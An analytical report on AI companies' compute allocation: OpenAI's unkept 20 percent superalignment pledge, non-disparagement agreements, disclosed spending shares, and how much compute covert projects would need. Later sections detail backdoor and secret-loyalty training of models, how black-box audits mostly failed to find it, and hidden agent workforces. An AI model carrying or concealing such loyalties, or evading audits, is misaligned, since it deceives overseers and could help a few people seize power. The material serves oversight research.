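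A lawyer cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood that AI development required massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's July 2023 plan had assumed that the mission did need it, at least for research on superintelligence. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims concerned the nonprofit mission, so we can learn little about the compute from the outcome.

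### What 20 percent could have meant

Leaving aside who was supposed to receive the compute, the pledge is ambiguous about how much OpenAI would provide and when. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year after the announcement, and its use tripled every year after that. Tripling may well be too low, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's stock of chips more than quadrupled during 2025. The table shows what four readings of the promise would require, in units and as a share of OpenAI's total use in the same year.

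| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total use (assumed) | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| A fifth of one year's compute at the 2023 level, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| The same amount, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity in every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
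| A fifth of current use in every year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. The words "secured to date" rule out the 800 units, unless OpenAI had already arranged all of its later growth by July 2023. Altman's August 2024 post has no such limit, so if we take him literally, he promised the largest amount in the table, though for a much wider range of work.

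The word "secured" is ambiguous, because a company can secure chips by contract long before they arrive. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI had contracted for 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and 400 in the fourth, it had secured 1,000 units, and 20 percent of that is 200. The true amount depends on agreements that OpenAI has not made public.

The team lasted about ten and a half months after the pledge, so all the evidence of what it received comes from the first year. Under two of the readings, a fifth of 2023 capacity and a fifth of current use, it would have received compute at a rate of 20 units a year from the start. If Kahn's sources are right that the team never had anything close to 20 percent, OpenAI did not keep the pledge under either reading.

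The sources' statement is consistent with OpenAI spreading the smaller amount evenly. At 5 units a year, the team would have received a little over 4 units before OpenAI disbanded it, still far below 20. The later figure of 1 to 2 percent is more informative. If it refers to the first year's 100 units, the team received 1 or 2 units of compute a year, well below the 5 it was due even if OpenAI had promised only the smaller amount.

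That conclusion is a little less secure if the New Yorker's figure refers to OpenAI's use in the spring of 2024. If use grew steadily at the assumed rate from 100 units a year in July 2023, it would have reached about 250 units a year by mid-May 2024. One to two percent of that is 2.5 to 5 units, so the top of the range would just meet the requirement, but only at the end and on the oldest chips.

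The first year's figures can't rule out the remaining reading, in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year. One of Kahn's sources gave a similar example, with 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk at the end. Such a schedule would have made some sense, since OpenAI planned to use vast amounts of compute only after it had built an automated researcher. But the team apparently never heard of such a schedule, and OpenAI disbanded the team long before the fourth year. The compute could now go only to other people working on the same problem.

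The four years end in July 2027. At the assumed growth rate, all 20 units would amount to about 0.7 percent of OpenAI's compute use in the final year, or less than three days of the whole company's use. If OpenAI could count every kind of safety work, as Kwon's letter implies, it would only need to show that this work used 0.5 percent of its compute over the four years. A company that trains and tests models on this scale would probably exceed that share without any special effort. OpenAI may therefore be able to say that it technically kept its promise, even though the superalignment team never received what most people thought it had been promised.

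### Who knew, and what it cost to speak

The team's members must have known about the shortage well before May 2024, since leaders were refusing their requests, and so must McGrew, Murati and the others who made those decisions. The board may also have known. If the shortage began at the start, Sutskever could have noticed it while he was still a director, but it is not publicly known whether he raised it with the other directors.

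Those other directors may have had little other information. Natasha McCauley, who served on the board until November 2023, testified in the Musk trial that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Piedmont Exedra does not connect her doubts with compute. But if directors distrusted what Altman told them, they would have had good reason to want another source of information about how chips were allocated. Sutskever could no longer provide that information as a board member after November 2023, when he left the board.

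The public learned of a compute shortage from Leike ten and a half months after the pledge, and four days later learned that it concerned the promised 20 percent. No estimate of the team's share appeared until 2026. There had been other signs of trouble at OpenAI. Besides Leike and Sutskever, at least six safety researchers from various teams had left in the months leading up to May 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leadership. Outsiders could see the departures but couldn't tell from them that one team was short of chips.

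The team could recognise the shortfall because OpenAI had promised it a specific share of compute, 20 percent. Most researchers at AI companies would like more compute, so without that figure the team's complaint would have meant little to the public. The team also had an obvious interest in getting the missing chips.

The team could tell that chips had not arrived but didn't know where they had gone. Leike blamed OpenAI's preference for products, and the New Yorker's sources suspected that the better hardware went to profitable work, but neither account includes records of how the chips were used.

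Kahn's sources on the shortage remained anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), or both. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back the vested equity of anyone who criticised the company publicly or acknowledged that the non-disparagement clause existed. It also told employees that they would lose the equity if they refused to sign. For someone who had worked there for several years, that equity could be a large part of their wealth.

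Because former employees were barred from mentioning the clause, their silence was hard to interpret. An outsider who didn't know about the agreements might reasonably have assumed that people who left quietly had no complaints. Current employees also risked losing their jobs if they spoke out, and the executives who had refused the team's requests were senior to them. These pressures plausibly explain why the team's members, who had known about the shortage for months, said nothing in public until its leaders had left, though they don't prove that anyone would otherwise have revealed it earlier.

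After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing its exit documents, and he invited former employees worried about their agreements to contact him. Even if OpenAI never used the power, employees deciding whether to talk to a journalist had reason to fear that it might, and they could not have known that Altman would later disown the clause.

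In June 2024 Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, which he later attached to his Senate testimony. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow because they focus on illegal activity. That is a serious limitation here, since it's far from obvious that a company breaks any law by giving a research team fewer chips than it announced.

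Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. Senator Grassley obtained a copy of their letter to its chairman and wrote to OpenAI that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. The five senators who asked about the 20 percent also asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. Kwon replied that it would, except where the company and the employee had agreed not to disparage each other.

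The senators also asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude people who publicly criticised it from tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. This didn't address the senators' request, because a former employee could keep every share and still be unable to sell any.

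## What published figures show about where compute goes

The superalignment team could compare the chips it received with a published promise of 20 percent. People outside AI companies rarely have even a published promise to compare against. They learn how companies divide their compute mostly from financial documents, some leaked and some published before a sale of shares, and from a few percentages that the companies have released.

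### OpenAI's spending in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research compute and $2 billion on inference. OpenAI owned few AI chips that year, so its payments to cloud companies cover nearly all the compute it used.

These figures are based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. According to press reports, the documents put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion. The research figure was amortised, meaning OpenAI had spread the cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the figure to $2 billion, which means $1 billion of its $5 billion total for research compute depends on that assumption. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion.

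The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI warns that they are not completely reliable but finds the total plausible, because OpenAI had revenue of around $3.7 billion that year and reportedly made large losses. The inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the research compute went into final training runs. It looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced between roughly spring 2024 and spring 2025. This period is slightly later than the one used for spending, because a company pays for training some months before a release. For most models, it converted an estimated number of operations into chip-hours and then into money.

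Suppose training GPT-4o took 2 × 10^25 operations on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, at 30 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The run would have used about 19 million chip-hours and cost about $37 million. Epoch AI's range of 1 to 5 × 10^25 operations gives a cost of $19 million to $94 million on the same assumptions.

All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 percent of spending on research compute. GPT-4.5 was probably the largest, though its cost is very uncertain. If it cost $1.2 billion, the top of its range, it would have taken 24 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute. Even in this extreme case, which combines all the high estimates, most of the money would have gone elsewhere.

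On the central estimate, about $4.5 billion went to work that did not directly produce a released model. Epoch AI names likely activities, such as experiments, synthetic data and basic research, but has no figure for any of them.

### The same calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI in 2024 might have been unusual. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu used the disclosures to repeat the calculation.

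| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

The Chinese companies reported their own research totals, but the cost of their final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu did not know the true utilisation or price, so they ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. In each round they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, because they thought these depend mainly on market conditions at the time.

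MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, close to Z.ai's. The 12.2 percent is somewhat too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's training runs but leaves the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosure covers compute bought from other companies but omits any research hardware Z.ai owns.

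Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the leaders should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have tested and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. Because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about why the shares differ.

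### How much compute each company has

A share of compute is hard to interpret without the total. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute each of five developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
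| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years, but it gave the figures as electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has to convert power into chips, and for the other companies it also uses financial filings, outside analysts' estimates and its own data centre studies.

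It isn't always clear which compute to count in a company's total. Epoch AI says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that it does not know how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business. It also considers it debatable whether to count the machines that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. The model's developer and the cloud company share the revenue from those machines.

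The interval for OpenAI spans more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, which is far too wide for an outsider to find a hidden project by subtracting known uses from the total. The total also may not include every chip that a company's leaders could obtain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half.

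The split between research and customers can also change quickly. Research took about 74 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but in 2025, according to Epoch AI, the company divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Research spending almost certainly grew even though its share fell. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies about $17 billion for 2025, with a little over $8 billion for research, compared with $5 billion in 2024. Someone who saw only the percentages might think that OpenAI had taken chips away from its researchers.

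### What Anthropic told investors

By contrast, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The article covers the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, a document that a company must release before it sells shares to the public.

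The prospectus gives no direct figure for research compute, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates it by subtraction. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of its models. The same calculation for a year earlier gives $1.2 billion, just over half of the total.

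Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The remaining $5.93 billion therefore covers everything from the final training run of a new Claude model to an employee's use of Claude to write a memo. Investors mainly want to know whether the company earns more from its customers than it spends serving them. They can judge that well from the accounts, which were not meant to show which research projects got the chips.

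The growth in research's share is consistent with the minimum that, according to Krishna Rao, Anthropic reserves for model development. Anthropic could presumably have sold some of the compute it kept for itself, since customers have consistently wanted more than it had, according to the same prospectus.

Anthropic also pays more for some of its compute than for the rest, so research's share of spending may differ from its share of chip-hours. Sacra, an investor research firm, reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Of this, $5 billion went to short-term compute, which costs more per unit.

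### Anthropic's figures for safety research

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* a month before the prospectus. The paper proposed that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. It also gave Anthropic's current figures for each.

Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety work in a sample week, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In research carried out by AI itself, safety's share was 12 percent. The week ran from 13 to 20 July 2026, and safety work included alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

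Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also cautioned that compute is an imperfect measure of how much a company invests in safety. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A company could hire many more safety researchers and barely change the percentage.

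If the two percentages are based on the same definitions, they also imply that AI-led work used at most half of all research compute. Call its share *a*. AI-led safety work then used 12 percent of *a*, which can't exceed the 6 percent of research compute that all safety work used. If *a* was a quarter, AI-led safety work used 3 percent of all research compute. Safety work led by people used the other 3 percent, which is 4 percent of the compute that people directed. Anthropic's separate finding that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research doesn't establish the value of *a*, because it is a share of the work and not of the compute.

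Some news reports soon described these figures differently. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". This presents a share of research compute as a share of all compute, and replaces several kinds of safety research with one activity that might not be research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) said AI-led work used 12 percent of research compute. EconoTimes probably misread the figure, since Soni, Infobae and Business Today all describe it as safety's share within AI-led work.

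The first change makes a considerable difference. If research took 66 percent of Anthropic's compute, which was its share by spending in the first half of the year, then 6 percent of research compute was only about 4 percent of the company's total. An employee who had read Bloomberg's version and then saw the true allocation might think that a third of the safety compute had disappeared.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

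OpenAI's figure of about 20 percent for its new safety monitoring has yet another denominator, the compute cost of the work being monitored. The system covers only the riskiest work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If that work uses a tenth of the company's compute before monitoring is added, monitoring takes just under 2 percent of the total.

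The table lists the main published shares with what each one measures.

| Share | What it counts | What it is a share of | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% (pledge) | Superintelligence alignment, later described as all safety work | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| OpenAI, 9.6% (estimate) | Final training runs of released models | Spending on research compute | 2024 |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Added cost of monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work | From August 2026 |
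| Anthropic, 6% | Safety work | Research compute | One week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, 12% | Safety work | Compute used in AI-led research | The same week |
| Anthropic, at least 66% (estimate) | Training, research and internal use | Spending on all compute and infrastructure | First half of 2026 |

This table does not show that Anthropic's 6 percent falls short of OpenAI's 20, or that OpenAI spends twice as much on monitoring as on final training runs.

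Safety's share of compute in one week may also not represent its share over a year. Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers use 6 units of compute every week, while the company's research as a whole uses 100 units in an ordinary week and 200 during a large training run. Safety's share is 6 percent in the ordinary week and 3 percent during the run, even though the safety researchers use the same amount of compute. Outsiders don't know which kind of week Anthropic measured. Regular reports would help, and Soni writes that the company plans to publish them.

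Safety work is harder to define, because much research improves both safety and capability. A method for catching a model's mistakes, for instance, can make the model less dangerous and easier to sell. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a standard format for companies' compute disclosures, and they count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, regardless of its effect on safety. They admit that this definition is imprecise and has many edge cases.

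The counting rule can change the safety share a company reports. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute: 3 on work that helps only safety, 3 on work that mainly helps safety but also improves capabilities, 4 on work that serves both equally, and 90 on capabilities alone. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the safety share is 3 percent. Of the mixed work, Anthropic's rule counts only the evenly balanced part as capabilities work, so the share would presumably be 6 percent. A company that counted everything with some benefit for safety could report 10 percent.

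People choose these rules for a purpose. Westover and Sheffield want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities (*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). They would much rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let a company relabel capabilities research as something else, so the safety share reported under their rule will be low by design. A company that wants credit for its safety work has the opposite incentive, and the two sides could get very different safety shares from the same records without either one lying.

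Dean and Larsen illustrate their format with an invented company. It spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 4 percent on other research, 4 percent on models that check customers' requests for misuse, and 21 percent on serving customers. The remaining 7 percent is idle because some machines are broken, waiting as spares or not yet in service. If all the other research concerns safety, the company could truthfully say that safety gets 4 percent of its compute, about 6 percent of its research compute, or 8 percent of its compute including the misuse checks.

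Published figures also differ in whether they include idle machines. Shares of spending include them, because a company pays for chips whether or not they are working, but shares calculated from records of completed jobs may not. In Dean and Larsen's example, excluding the idle 7 percent would raise research from 68 to 73 percent of the total.

### How much remains unattributed

Outsiders can use these figures to measure roughly how much compute they can't match to a known model or product. For OpenAI in 2024, it was the $4.5 billion of research compute that did not go into final training runs. That was about 90 percent of the company's spending on research compute and two-thirds of its spending on all compute. The unmatched share of research compute was about 77 percent at MiniMax and about 88 percent at Z.ai.

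Anthropic's prospectus does not separate final training runs from other research. If final runs took about 10 to 23 percent of research compute, as at the other three companies, then between 51 and 60 percent of Anthropic's total compute spending in early 2026 would be unattributed. Anthropic's figure of 6 percent for safety hardly reduces the unattributed share, because it does not show which projects received that compute.

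OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax, and the two companies are in different countries and have different businesses, but most research compute was unattributed at both. Developing a model takes many experiments that fail or produce only a small improvement, and companies have commercial reasons to keep the successful ones to themselves. A company with no covert project would therefore still have a large unattributed share, so a large share alone is not a reason for alarm.

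Outsiders also don't know how large a share of compute would be abnormal. MiniMax's and Z.ai's shares differ by about ten percentage points, and Denain and Wu can't say with confidence why. Ten percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was worth $500 million, about what all its final training runs cost that year.

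## How much compute a concealed project would need

Unexplained compute worth $500 million would be more than enough for some covert projects and too little for others. Leaders could alter an existing model to give it a secret loyalty, or train one for a long period, perhaps to make it much better at hacking. They could also train a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from scratch, or secretly run a large number of AI agents on unmodified models. The smallest of these projects might use one chip for about a day, and the largest might use more than 200,000 chips for three months.

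### One calculation for all four

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 30 percent utilisation, the number of operations it performs in a day is

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^19

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Over 90 days the chip performs about 2.3 × 10^21 operations. To find how many chips a project would occupy for 90 days, we divide its total operations by that number. Ninety days is a realistic length for a large training run, since AI 2027 puts GPT-4's run in 2022 at about three months.

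Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5 × 10^26. The table applies the calculation to an imaginary company with one million H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 times that much computing power, and SpaceXAI had about 0.6 times as much.

| Project | Operations | H100s for 90 days | Share of one million | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
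|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty in a small model | 3 × 10^19 | One chip for 29 hours | 0.000001% | $60 |
| Secret loyalty in a very large model, with a tenfold margin | 10^23 | 43 | 0.004% | $190,000 |
| Further training on the scale of GPT-4's whole training | 2 × 10^25 | 8,700 | 0.9% | $37 million |
| New model on the scale of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 217,000 | 22% | $940 million |
| Workforce of 6,000 to 7,500 agents | – | 10,000 | 1% | $43 million |

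The loyalty figures come from a published experiment and the workforce figure from a forecast. All the figures depend on assumptions about time and efficiency. Finishing a training project in 30 days would take three times as many chips, and halving utilisation would double the number needed. Errors in these assumptions could reverse the order of further training and the workforce, which are nearly the same size, but the loyalty projects would still be by far the smallest and the new model by far the largest.

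Epoch AI offers a rough check on the calculation. It says a company with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The table implies about 115, if the company used its chips for nothing else.

### Giving a model a secret loyalty

The smallest figure in the table is based on *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty. They started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The loyalty was to a politician whom they don't name. The models were supposed to encourage harmful action when a user showed extreme views that could benefit this politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants.

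The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations. In new conversations that met the conditions for the loyalty, all three models showed it about 70 percent of the time. They showed it by mistake at most 2.5 percent of the time when the user wasn't extreme, and at most 1 percent when the user supported a different politician.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Counting repeats, each model trained on about 81,000 conversations, or about 163 million tokens if each conversation contains 2,000. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this comes to about 3 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could perform in about 29 hours. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because the length of the conversations is a guess. The estimate also leaves out the compute for writing the conversations, testing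 the result and any failed attempts.

Frontier models are much larger. AI 2027 forecast that by early 2027 they would use roughly 10 trillion parameters for each token. The same training on a model of that size would take about 10^22 operations, which four H100s could do in 90 days. If testing and failed attempts multiplied this by ten, the project would need 43 chips, still 0.004 percent of the imaginary company's stock.

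This assumes that a very large model needs no more examples than a small one. The experiment partly supports this, since the loyalty appeared equally often in the smallest and largest models after the same training. But 10 trillion parameters is about 300 times the size of the largest model that Lamerton and Roger tried.

The complexity of the loyalty may matter more. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour in which a fixed phrase from the user produces a fixed reply. The model learned it perfectly from fewer than 900 examples. The secret loyalty needed the full training set of about 60,000 and still failed in 30 percent of the relevant conversations.

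Davidson and colleagues worry about a still broader loyalty, which would lead a model to serve its principal in many different situations and pass the loyalty on to later models. Lamerton and Roger didn't try to train this, so we can't learn from their experiment how much compute it would take. If the broader loyalty took a thousand times as much training as the narrow one, giving it to a model with 10 trillion parameters would require about 10^25 operations. That is 4,300 chips running for 90 days, or 0.4 percent of the stock.

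The human effort was also modest. Two researchers wrote the paper, with funding from the Future of Life Institute. This seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' view in 2025 that secretly making a prominent system loyal would take a lot of human technical work. But Lamerton and Roger worked with small open models and didn't have to hide anything from colleagues or get past a company's own tests. Their experiment shows that the training itself takes little compute, but it is less informative about the rest of the work.

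### Finding the loyalty afterwards

If so few chips are involved, the compute budget is a poor place to look for a secret loyalty. An obvious alternative is to test the finished model. Lamerton and Roger did this by examining only the text their models produced, and they varied how much the auditor knew. The least informed auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Better-informed auditors knew that the objective might be a secret loyalty, and some also knew either who the principal was or what activated the loyalty. The best-informed auditor knew both.

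The auditors tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalty or writing the beginning of an answer for it to continue. Those who didn't know the principal's name never found the loyalty, even when they knew what activated it. Each technique produced only 30 responses per model and level of knowledge, so any single result is weak evidence. But none of the 1,800 responses these auditors got in the main comparison revealed the loyalty. Auditors who knew the name did slightly better. Their best result came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly, which revealed the loyalty in five of 30 responses (17 percent).

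Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It too failed to activate the loyalty when it wasn't told who the principal was. With full information, it found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three loyal models, but it found similar behaviour in 70 percent of those with the smallest Qwen model before any loyalty training. An auditor could therefore mistake a model that readily gives harmful advice for one that serves a particular person.

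The detection rates may be low partly because the loyalty was weak. It activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the ones Lamerton and Roger prepared to measure it. A loyalty that helped someone seize power would probably have to act in many more situations, which would give auditors more chances to see it. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable, but they did not test whether this would also make it easier to find.

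Auditors could test a model for loyalty to many possible principals under many possible conditions and compare the results. When Lamerton and Roger used Petri to look for loyalty to four other politicians, the true principal stood out on three of Petri's four measures. But they think an exhaustive search would take too much compute to be practical.

An AI company may have enough compute for this search. Testing 100 possible principals under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations. If each conversation contains 50,000 tokens and the model performs 600 billion operations per token, the top of the range for GPT-5 in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, the search would occupy about eight H100s for 90 days at 10 percent utilisation. The auditing model and the scoring might multiply this several times, but the total would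 still be tiny for a company with a million chips. Choosing the right candidates is the harder problem. The company's own leaders would have to be on the list, and the auditors might work for them.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on mostly ordinary conversations. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then rated 100 random conversations from each training set on a five-point scale of concern.

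| Share of loyalty data in the set | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, from the loyalty data |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A random sample of 100 from these sets would contain about 12, 6 and 3 loyalty conversations on average. Haiku therefore gave its highest rating to perhaps only a third to a half of them, but Lamerton and Roger point out that one such conversation is enough to start an investigation. After dilution, the loyalty still appeared in 55 to 65 percent of the relevant test conversations. On the earlier assumption about length, even the most diluted version would have taken only about five days on one H100.

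An auditor can only do this with access to the training data, which the scheduler's job records don't contain. Lamerton and Roger also warn that more sophisticated attackers might craft data that passes the check. They did not try methods that examine the inside of a model, but they recommend more work on them. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect an earlier kind of backdoor. It is not yet known whether these measurements can also detect secret loyalties.

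### Further training and new models

Projects that make a model more capable need far more compute, but extended further training has no standard size. The table assumes that it takes as many operations as GPT-4's entire training, which may be less than leading companies use openly. AI 2027 guessed that in 2024 OpenAI used an average of 100,000 H100s for two and a half months on reinforcement learning. Spread over 90 days, the same work would take about 83,000 chips, or 8 percent of the imaginary company's chips.

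Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently. At Denain and Wu's range of 5 to 20 percent utilisation, the table's 8,700 chips would rise to between 13,000 and 52,000. A serious attempt to give a model secret new capabilities might therefore take 1 to 8 percent of the company's compute for a quarter.

Training a new model on the scale of Grok 4 would take 22 percent of the imaginary company's chips for 90 days. Averaged over a year, that is about 5 percent of its compute, close to the 7 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending that went to final training runs for all its released models. This estimate excludes experiments. OpenAI's final runs accounted for about a tenth of its research compute that year, so a project that repeated all of this research would need over two million chips for 90 days, more than twice what the imaginary company has.

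A covert project could avoid most of that expense by using the company's existing methods and data. Its leaders could save even more by starting from the company's latest model, so they would need an unusual reason to train one from scratch. Training from scratch would be the easiest kind of project to notice from its compute use, but it would probably also be the least useful to them.

New frontier models may soon be much larger than Grok 4. The AI 2027 forecast has the leading company finish a training run of 4 × 10^27 operations in February 2026, eight times Grok 4's estimated total. On the assumptions in the table, this run would take 1.7 million H100s over 90 days, or roughly 640,000 over the about eight months that AI 2027 allows. A company couldn't do a run this large in secret without giving up a very large part of its normal work.

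Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI added about 3,700 H100-equivalents a day during 2025. At that pace, it would add the 8,700 chips needed for further training in a little over two days and the 217,000 needed for a new model in about two months.

Growth in spending has a similar effect. One percent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026 is $500 million, the amount the company spent on final training runs of released models in 2024. At $2 per chip-hour and 30 percent utilisation, $500 million pays for about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, which is about 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4, or half of that used for Grok 4. A 1 percent difference can therefore conceal a project that would have dominated a leading company's training budget two years earlier, though it may look too small to investigate.

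These figures describe projects inside a company, but some published estimates of hidden compute concern countries. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Her median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, and enough for three projects on the scale of Grok 4 at once. Her estimate is of chips entering a country, whereas a company's leaders can take chips the company already has without changing its total.

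### A hidden workforce

A company that already has a capable model doesn't need a training run to create a workforce of AI agents. The size of the workforce depends on how many copies of the model the available chips can run, and estimates of that number vary widely.

AI 2027 forecast in April 2025 that the leading company would use 6 percent of its compute to run AI researchers throughout 2027. In the first quarter, 400,000 H100-equivalents would run 300,000 copies. In the last quarter, a million H100-equivalents would run 600,000 copies, although the forecast's summary gives about a million copies. At these rates of 0.6 to 0.75 copies per H100-equivalent, a company with a million H100-equivalents could run 6,000 to 7,500 copies on 1 percent of its stock. AI 2027 assumes chips designed specifically for running models, and expects each copy to think about 20 times as fast as a person early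 in the year.

Epoch AI has more recent estimates for the whole world. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected shipments of the high-speed memory that limits AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents working at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open models.

Comparing this with AI 2027's figure requires a chip count. AI 2027 forecast production of about 96 million H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027. If that is right, Epoch AI's range implies 0.3 to 1.8 agents per H100-equivalent, or about 3,400 to 18,000 on 10,000 chips. AI 2027's 6,000 to 7,500 falls inside that range, though the comparison is very rough because it combines two forecasts.

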